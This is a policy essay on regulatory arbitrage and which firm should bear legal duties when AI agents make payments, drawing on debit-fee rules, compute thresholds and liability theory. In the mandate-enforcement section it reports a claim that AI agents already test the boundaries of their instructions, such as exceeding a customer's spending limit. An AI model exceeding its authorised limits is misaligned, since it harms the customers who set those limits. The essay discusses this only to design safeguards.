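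In September 2026, Chime (2026) agreed to buy Stride for $590 million. If regulators approve, Chime expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and become a bank holding company. The Federal Reserve would then supervise the whole group, and Chime's assets would be counted together with the bank's. Chime says it will keep its assets below $10 billion for the foreseeable future. It would thus accept much more supervision but still avoid the fee cap and keep its higher fees.

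The cap itself is being challenged in court. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, argued that the Federal Reserve had set it too high by letting banks recover costs that Congress had excluded. A federal judge agreed in August 2025 and struck down the rule, but suspended the decision during the appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ND District Court Invalidates Longstanding Debit Card Interchange Rule* (2025). The Eighth Circuit appeals court unanimously upheld the ruling on 26 October 2026 and said the Federal Reserve must rewrite the rule. KFGO's *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop* (2026) reports that this will not take effect until the Federal Reserve has had a chance to appeal again, so the existing cap still applies.

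A federal judge in Kentucky reached the opposite conclusion in a similar case, ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, was due to hear that dispute in October, according to *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks* (Pizzolato, 2026). If the two appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court is more likely to take up the question.

A victory for the shops could make partnering with a small bank more attractive. Large banks spent an average of 4.1 cents on authorising, clearing and settling each transaction in 2023, excluding fraud losses. If the new cap came close to that figure and exempt fees stayed where they are, the gap between capped and exempt fees would grow from 28 cents to about 47 cents per transaction. The exemption comes from the statute, so the Federal Reserve cannot remove it by rewriting its rule.

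Agent platforms already rely on licensed firms to take payments. That they will choose partners because they are exempt is still a prediction, but they would have a financial incentive to do so. Suppose a platform issued its own debit card through a small bank exempt from the cap on debit card fees, and each customer's agent made 200 purchases of $50 a year. The fees would come to about $121 per customer, compared with $49 under the cap. With a million customers, shops would pay an extra $72 million a year, which the platform and its bank would share.

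The usual legal response is to hold the licensed partner responsible and make it control the other firm. That works only if the partner can see what the other firm does, and the banks that relied on Synapse's ledger could not. Congress could also close the fee gap by counting transactions that a bank processes for large partners, but it has not.

### Staying below the number

A bank that grows from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion in assets loses the fee exemption on all its debit transactions, not just the additional ones. If it handles 200 million transactions a year and its average fee falls from 51 to 23 cents, its annual revenue falls by $56 million. It therefore has a strong reason to stop growing, or to grow by a lot at once.

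ICLE, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, argues that fixed thresholds encourage lobbying as well as arbitrage. It adds that many are not indexed to inflation, so they cover more firms over time without anyone deciding that they should. The Durbin Amendment's $10 billion threshold would be roughly $15 billion today if Congress had indexed it to consumer prices.

The AI equivalents are the thresholds for training compute and, in California and New York, for revenue. A developer could stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations or spread the work over several models. OpenAI's o1-mini showed that a model can be very capable below that threshold, but small models are also cheaper to run, which is a sufficient reason to build them. There is no good public evidence that any developer has held back a model to stay under a threshold.

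The incentive to stay below the threshold is also weaker than it is for banks. A developer that crosses California's threshold must publish documents and report incidents, which costs little compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that held back its best model to avoid this expense would probably lose far more in sales. That could change if lawmakers required a licence or an expensive audit at the same threshold.

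Lawmakers have several ways to stop firms from avoiding a threshold. The Durbin Amendment counts the assets of a bank's affiliates, and California's test counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a company gains nothing by dividing either among subsidiaries. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. American law on cash reporting goes further by making avoidance a crime. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits up deposits to avoid the report can be prosecuted even if the money was obtained legally. A similar offence for keeping a training run below a compute threshold would be hard to enforce, because a developer can nearly always give a technical reason for stopping when it did.

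### Disclaiming a use that continues

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, announced in 2019 that it would stop serving American customers. According to US prosecutors, it kept many of its most valuable ones and encouraged them to hide their location. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to charges that included operating an unlicensed money transmitting business, and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. Binance disclaimed a group of customers rather than a purpose, but it was trying to do business in a regulated market while telling the authorities that it was outside that market.

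General-purpose AI assistants raise a milder version of this problem. Their developers can warn people not to rely on them for financial advice, but people ask for it anyway. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, expects that whoever controls the assistant may influence which products customers see, how the assistant ranks them and who makes money from the sale. A developer could therefore profit from financial decisions while its terms disclaim any role in them.

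It is easy to observe that developers disclaim certain uses and that those uses continue. Nobody has shown that a developer wrote a disclaimer to avoid a licence while promoting the use it disclaimed. Most products have uses that their makers would rather not encourage, and misuse by a few customers does not change the maker's business. For example, a company that makes kitchen knives is not in the weapons trade because a few customers misuse them.

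Jurisdictions differ on how much a disclaimer matters. Colorado gives real weight to an assistant's terms of use, while the Commission's draft guidelines would give more weight to its advertising, and the FCA expects safeguards in addition to a disclaimer.

Developers would find it hard to claim they don't know how people use their assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published research that sorts users' conversations by topic, so a large developer can estimate how many people ask its assistant which mortgage to take. If many do and the assistant still names lenders, the disclaimer doesn't accurately describe the product.

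### Telling arbitrage from ordinary design

Most firms outside the perimeter are there for good reasons. A company that rents servers to fifty payment firms could not take anyone's money, and making it hold capital and vet its directors like a payment firm would raise prices and do little to protect customers. Lawmakers also sometimes intend firms to use a licensed partner. The EU created a licence for payment initiation so that one supervised firm could connect many shops and apps, such as a travel app, to banks.

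A firm's intentions are a poor test, since nearly every company takes legal advice on how to keep its costs down. A supervisor can check the facts in the table more easily.

| Fact to establish | Suggests ordinary design | Suggests arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| What changed when the firm left the perimeter | Money, control or risk moved to another firm | Only the contract or the description changed |
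| What the licensed partner can do | It sees each transaction and sometimes refuses one | It passes on whatever it receives |
| Whether the structure makes sense without the rule | It is cheaper or works better anyway | It adds cost and complexity that only the rule explains |
| Who bears the loss if the firm fails | A supervised firm with capital or insurance | Customers, or nobody that they can identify |
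| How the firm describes itself | The same way to regulators, investors and customers | As technology to regulators and as finance to customers |

The partner's real power and where the loss falls deserve the most weight, because they bear directly on whether customers have the protection a licence would give them. The structure's business purpose is more useful as supporting evidence, because a company can usually find a commercial reason for an arrangement after its lawyers have proposed it.

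Chime's partner banks hold the deposits and are supervised and insured, which counts strongly in Chime's favour. But its preference for *small* banks would be much harder to explain without the fee rule. In its announcement of the Stride purchase, Chime also calls itself "America's #1 choice for banking" and, further down, says that it is not a bank. Chime probably used its partners legitimately to provide banking services, but also took advantage of a fee exemption that Congress wrote for others.

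The same facts would help with the agent that buys a train ticket to Cardiff every Friday under a standing mandate. If the platform says that its licensed payment partner initiates the payments, a supervisor could ask the partner for its records of the past year. A partner that checked each order against the customer's limits and rejected those that failed was doing its licensed job. If it forwarded four million orders without checking any, the platform was in practice deciding which payments to make and relying on the partner only for its licence.

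## Principles for deciding which layer should carry the duties

Firms that stay outside the regulatory perimeter usually do so by changing something minor, such as a contract clause, a label or a partner, while their business stays the same. Lawmakers can make this harder by tying duties to facts that firms can't easily change. Regulators, courts and scholars have proposed or applied several principles for doing this. Each has drawbacks, and some conflict when several firms build one agent.

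### Regulate the function, whatever the firm calls itself

The FCA applied this principle when it told technology companies that their label does not remove the need for authorisation. Nannini and colleagues take a similar approach to EU law. They decide which rules apply by looking at the field an agent works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. An agent's internal design is a poor guide because most agents share the same one, in which a language model calls outside tools.

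A regulator could list the actions that matter, such as sending a payment order, submitting a loan application or using a stored credential to spend a customer's money. A firm whose software took any of these actions as a business would need permission or an exclusion, but a firm whose software only searched train timetables would not.

Firms would have to recheck their products against the list whenever they added a feature. The list could also be too broad, because a web browser that fills in a saved card number uses a stored credential. The regulator could exclude software that acts only when a person clicks, which would exempt the browser but not an agent that makes purchases while its customer is asleep.

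The SCHUFA ruling suggests how to assign duties when two firms split a function. The court treated a credit score as a decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A supervisor could reason the same way about a platform that picks the seller, the fare and the time of purchase, and leaves its licensed partner only to send the order.

### Exclusions that a supervisor can check

Supervisors can check who held a customer's money far more easily than they can check whether a marketplace had enough room to negotiate. For AI agents, similarly easy facts to check include which firm's key can be used to spend the money, who sets the spending limit and whether the customer approves each purchase.

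A firm that relies on an exclusion should also have to notify the supervisor, as the limited network exclusion already requires above a certain size. Voluntary contact has been patchy. In their November letter on personal AI agents, the four UK digital regulators complained that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). A short form stating what the agent can do and which exclusion the firm relies on would take little effort.

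Tests based on simple facts are easier to manipulate than broad standards. A platform could ask a customer to tap "OK" once for forty purchases and say that she approved each of them. The supervisor would need power to examine what actually happened, and could use the notice to decide where to look. A firm trying to evade the rules might not notify anyone, but it is much easier to prove that a firm gave no notice than that it ran an unlicensed payment service.

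### One firm that answers to the customer

Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has said that accountability "must remain clear" where firms use agents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. For a customer, this should mean knowing which single firm will handle her complaint and refund her if the agent breaks her instructions. She should not have to find out whether the model, the platform or the integrator caused the error. Payment law already works this way for unauthorised transfers, which the customer's bank refunds first.

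The operator is the natural candidate because the customer sees its name. But a small travel company would then pay for its suppliers' mistakes and have to recover the money from much larger firms. Insurance could cover part of this cost, and the law could limit the operator's liability. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue accepts that the AI developer or adviser may be best placed to prevent negligent financial advice and failed transactions. He opposes making AI advisers insure customers against market losses, which the advisers cannot control. On that view, a firm would compensate a customer if the agent bought the wrong fund, but not if it bought the right fund and the price soon fell.

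An operator can refund a ticket without being able to prevent the next mistake. For prevention, law and economics has a different test.

### The least-cost avoider

The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. The idea goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Courts use the idea to allocate liability, and lawmakers can use it to decide which firm must test a product or add a safeguard.

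To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose an agent buys 10,000 tickets a year for the wrong day, at £40 each.

| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Operator's staff check each ticket | £300,000 | £20,000 | £320,000 |
| Integrator adds a confirmation screen | £20,000 | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| Model developer retrains the model | £2,000,000 | £40,000 | £2,040,000 |

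The integrator is the least-cost avoider, although the operator's checks would catch more mistakes. The result changes if many products have the same fault. Adding a confirmation screen to each of *n* identical products costs £60,000 × *n*, while retraining the model costs £2,000,000 + £40,000 × *n*. Above 100 products, retraining is cheaper, and the duty should move to the model developer.

Perhaps no firm in the stack can do this calculation. The operator receives the complaints, the platform has the logs, the integrator controls the screen, and the developer might not know that 300 products share the fault. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test to identify the party best placed to compare the costs and act on the result. That works well for a factory owner who knows the machines. In an AI supply chain, as Reed and colleagues point out, no single firm has all the information,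 so a duty to prevent harm has to come with a duty on other firms to pass on what they know.

Placing the duties on only one firm can also be a mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, under which a party that could reduce the harm will invest too little in doing so if it would bear none of the loss. At present, the employee who approves an agent's last step may be exposed to the loss while the designer of the memory that caused the error is not.

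An experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe shows why testing at one layer is not enough. Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its own offices, where performance improved substantially after the company upgraded the models and oversight tools. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. This anecdote covers only two offices, but it is a good reason to make operators test agents with their own customers even if the developer has already tested the model.

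Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests considering each actor's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. These two criteria can point to different firms. For example, a five-person integrator may be able to add a confirmation screen but unable to repay a £400,000 loss. A supervisor could address this by requiring the integrator to carry insurance.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses the least-cost avoider principle to argue against placing duties on model developers. If a registered securities firm uses a generic model, the firm is probably better placed than the developer to prevent breaches of securities law, because it has a compliance team. This argument is persuasive when such a firm stands between the model and the investor, but much weaker when a developer's own assistant recommends shares directly to the public.

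### When answerability and control conflict

If the travel company alone must refund customers, its suppliers have less reason to prevent mistakes. If the law instead divides responsibility by degree of control, each firm can blame the other three, and a customer owed £40 will probably give up.

Lawmakers can ease this conflict by separating what firms owe the customer from what they owe the supervisor and one another. The operator would handle refunds, while each supplier would have to test, log and report problems in its own layer. The operator would also need a right to recover its losses from the supplier at fault. The new EU payment rules would give shops and payment firms a similar right against gateways.

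*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording which firm holds each layer of an AI system. Registering a downstream firm as owner of the finished system would not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. This would make it harder for a supplier to hand over its responsibilities along with the software.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) goes further and quantifies responsibility. An entry R[*p*, *ω*, *d*] between 0 and 1 measures party *p*'s share of responsibility for a harmful event *ω* on a dimension *d*. For example, if the model returned the wrong date and the integrator had removed the confirmation step, the model's developer might score 0.8 for causing the mistake and the integrator 0.9 for failing to catch it.

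Investigators will rarely have evidence precise enough for such decimals, and someone still has to decide how much each dimension counts. However, the method shows that without records, an investigator can identify which parties took part but has no causal basis for dividing responsibility among them.

### Counting connected firms together

American debit-fee law and California's SB 53 both count a firm's affiliates when they apply a size threshold. Supervisors could combine affiliates' functions in the same way. If one subsidiary chooses what to buy and another sends the payment order, a supervisor would treat the group as doing both. Groups would have to track what each subsidiary does, which most large ones can manage.

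This does not cover separate companies that work together under a contract, like Chime and its partner banks. Counting every business partner would go too far, because a start-up would be treated as if it were as large as its cloud provider. A more workable rule would count two firms together only when one can direct how the other performs the regulated function. Lawyers would dispute what "direct" means, but they could point to evidence, such as who can change the spending limits.

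### Graded duties

A firm that faces either a full licence or no duties has a strong reason to keep its activities just short of what requires a licence. The graduated tools that Mills recommends, such as the designated activities regime, would add intermediate levels of regulation. EU payment law already has one for firms that only provide account information.

For agents, duties could rise with the power to spend. This is one possible scale:

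| What the platform can do | Possible duties |
|---|---|
| Fill a basket that the customer pays for herself | None beyond consumer and data protection law |
| Pay after the customer approves each purchase | Notify the supervisor and keep records |
| Pay alone within limits that her bank enforces | Register and let her cancel at any time |
| Pay alone within limits that the platform enforces | Insurance and a security inspection before launch |
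| Hold her money | Full authorisation |

Participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable similarly suggested insurance for high-value transactions and transparency for smaller ones. One participant wanted regulatory relief for early-stage and low-volume firms.

A scale with more steps has more boundaries to argue about, but a firm gains less by stopping just short of a small step than a large one. The middle steps also give platforms a reason to leave control of the limits with the customer's bank.

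### Reviewing the boundary

The FCA publishes a regular Perimeter Report on where the boundary may need to move. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this year's edition focuses on technological change, AI-driven business models and gaps that expose consumers or markets to harm. AI can change a lot between editions. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between starting his review in late 2025 and publishing it in July 2026.

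A fixed review date is easier for firms to plan for than an emergency change after a scandal, and a review can leave the law unchanged. Frequent reviews can still unsettle firms that have just paid for legal advice. The FCA's report is also limited because only the government can move the boundary. If the Treasury had to answer each recommendation within, say, six months, the report would be harder to ignore.

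### Making control traceable

These principles depend on finding out who told an agent to do what. Mills describes six building blocks for what he calls agentic finance: data, identity, authorisation and delegation, payments, liability, and supervision and audit. The blocks are meant to help agents operate safely across firms, and would also give a supervisor much of the evidence it needs.

Identity comes first because when an agent contacts a bank today, the bank may have no reliable way to tell whose agent it is or whether it is an impostor. The UK has no definition of agent identity and no register of agent operators. Payment companies and business software companies are developing separate identity systems that do not work together. Mills wants an agent's identity to link it to a verified customer and to the authority that customer gave the agent.

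That authority would be a mandate setting out what the agent may do, up to what limit, and how the customer can cancel it. At payment, a firm could check that the mandate was still valid without asking the customer again. Existing open-banking consent has limits and can be cancelled, but it is designed for a person to click "approve", so it is not well suited to an agent that acts weeks later.

The third element is a record of what the agent did, on what authority and with what result. Mills distinguishes goal data (what the customer wanted), observation data (what the agent could see) and outcome data (what happened). Suppose the customer asked for a ticket for 11 December and the agent bought one for 18 December. If the goal data contains 18 December, the mistake was in interpreting her request. If it contains 11 December and the observation data contains a timetable for the 18th, an investigator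 should look at the search tool. The operator could then recover the fare from the firm responsible for that part.

Mandates need enforcement as well as records. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable asked what happens if a customer sets a maximum of £200 and the agent finds the product for £202. They said there was already evidence of AI systems testing the boundaries of their instructions. Nannini and colleagues favour restricting an agent's permissions outside the language model. A bank that rejects any payment above £200 protects the customer better than a limit written in the agent's instructions.

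Mills prefers to rely on the FCA's work to extend open banking to savings, investments and other products, but acknowledges that this may take longer than AI adoption. He would accept a separate protocol for agents as an alternative or a first step. Delay matters because a bank that cannot tell who would bear a loss caused by an outside agent will probably require the customer to confirm every step. Firms should keep only the records needed for an investigation, because detailed records of what millions of people want to buy would attract advertisers and thieves.

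### The case for restraint

UK Finance (2025), the banking industry's trade body, argues that regulators should not introduce rules or guidance on agents prematurely, and should aim supervision at specific points of genuine uncertainty. Many respondents to Mills similarly wanted to know how existing rules apply and did not ask for a new framework.

Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms because much of the cost is fixed. A requirement that costs £100,000 a year adds 2p per customer for a platform with five million customers and £20 for one with 5,000. Rules meant to control large technology companies could therefore protect them from competition. Exempting small firms outright is also risky, since a platform with 5,000 wealthy customers may be able to spend a great deal of their money. A threshold based on how much money a platform's agents can spend would fit the risk better than one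 based on staff or revenue.

Duplicated duties are also a problem. Nannini and colleagues list eight EU instruments or areas of law, besides the AI Act, that can apply to an agent's provider, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. A customer-service agent that issues refunds can trigger several of them at once. Regulators could accept one incident report under all of these laws, and should probably arrange that before adding another reporting form.

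Developers of general-purpose AI can also argue that they cannot foresee every use. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) lists the bluntness of upstream interventions among the factors that should shape policy. A rule requiring a developer to prevent all bad mortgage advice might lead it to block every question about mortgages, including harmless ones. Regulators can more reasonably ask the developer to test general abilities, warn customers before changing the model and act on reports of faults.

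Together, these arguments make a strong case against licensing every layer. They are weaker against requiring notices and basic records, which impose little burden and would show whether stricter rules were needed.

### An open-weight model on a home computer

Suppose a commuter downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can copy and run) and connects it to free agent software that volunteers wrote. She stores her bank login on her own computer and tells the agent to buy a ticket to Cardiff every Friday.

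The principle of one answerable firm fails here because no firm is the operator. The user is acting for herself, not as a business, the developer cannot see what she does or withdraw her copy of the model, and the volunteers have no customers. If the developer had to answer for every copy, it would be responsible for copies it cannot control and might stop releasing models. Making the volunteers answer instead would probably end the project.

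That leaves the firms the agent has to deal with. Her bank could let her authorise her agent to spend up to £60 a week, and only with ticket sellers. This would limit the damage no matter who wrote the software. She would probably have to pay for a wrong ticket within those limits, as she does when she books the wrong day herself, and the bank should tell her so.

A register of approved agents that admitted only companies could leave a consumer worse off, because she would have to use an agent from a large technology company, which might have its own reasons for preferring one seller. Individuals should therefore be able to register a home-built agent, much as they can register a home-built car. If a company sold her a ready-made box and updated its software remotely, the company could see and change the agent's behaviour, so the usual duties should apply to the company.

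### An agent that hires another firm's agent

Suppose the travel company's agent also has to book a hotel. It hires another company's booking agent and authorizes it to spend £150. The second agent reserves a non-refundable room in Cardiff, California.

If a travel company uses another company's AI agent and the agent makes a mistake, the travel company should refund the customer, who has never heard of the supplier. A builder who hires a bad plumber likewise still has to answer to the homeowner. But the supplier can fix the fault, so it should have to test its agent, keep records and repay the travel company. If the supplier's software sends the payment order, the supplier needs its own permission or a licensed partner, because the travel company cannot lend out a licence.

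When an agent delegates a job to a second agent, it should pass on a mandate too. The second agent's authority should never exceed the first agent's, so its mandate would specify a hotel in Cardiff, Wales, for the right nights and at no more than £150. Cancelling the first mandate should cancel the second. The travel company would find it easier to recover its money if the request it sent had named the country.

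The travel company cannot vet every agent on the internet, and some belong to firms in places where no supervisor will help. It could allow its agent to hire only registered agents, or it could accept unregistered ones and bear any loss itself. Each option has drawbacks, but the customer does not have to choose between them.

### An assistant that gains the power to pay

If a company's budgeting assistant shows two million people what they spend, and the company decides to add bill payments, it should notify the supervisor and get any permission it needs before switching the feature on. That could delay a useful product for months. Graded duties would help, because the company could start with payments that customers approve one at a time. The Clifford Chance roundtable also pointed to the FCA's live testing, in which firms try products with real customers and transactions.

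In a harder version, the company makes no decision. Its assistant can already browse the web but always gets stuck at checkout pages. The model developer then releases an update that lets the assistant complete them. A strict function test might make the company an unauthorised payment firm overnight. A rule based only on what the company had announced would miss the change.

The trigger should therefore be the power the platform gives the assistant, which a supervisor can also check. If the platform blocks checkout pages and stores no card details, the assistant cannot pay, however capable the model becomes. The platform would have to keep that block in place until someone at the company decided to remove it. The developer would have to warn its customers of major changes in what the model can do.

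Customers can still bypass the block by typing a card number into the conversation. The platform should detect the number and refuse to use it. If it cannot do that reliably, the supervisor should treat the assistant as able to make payments.
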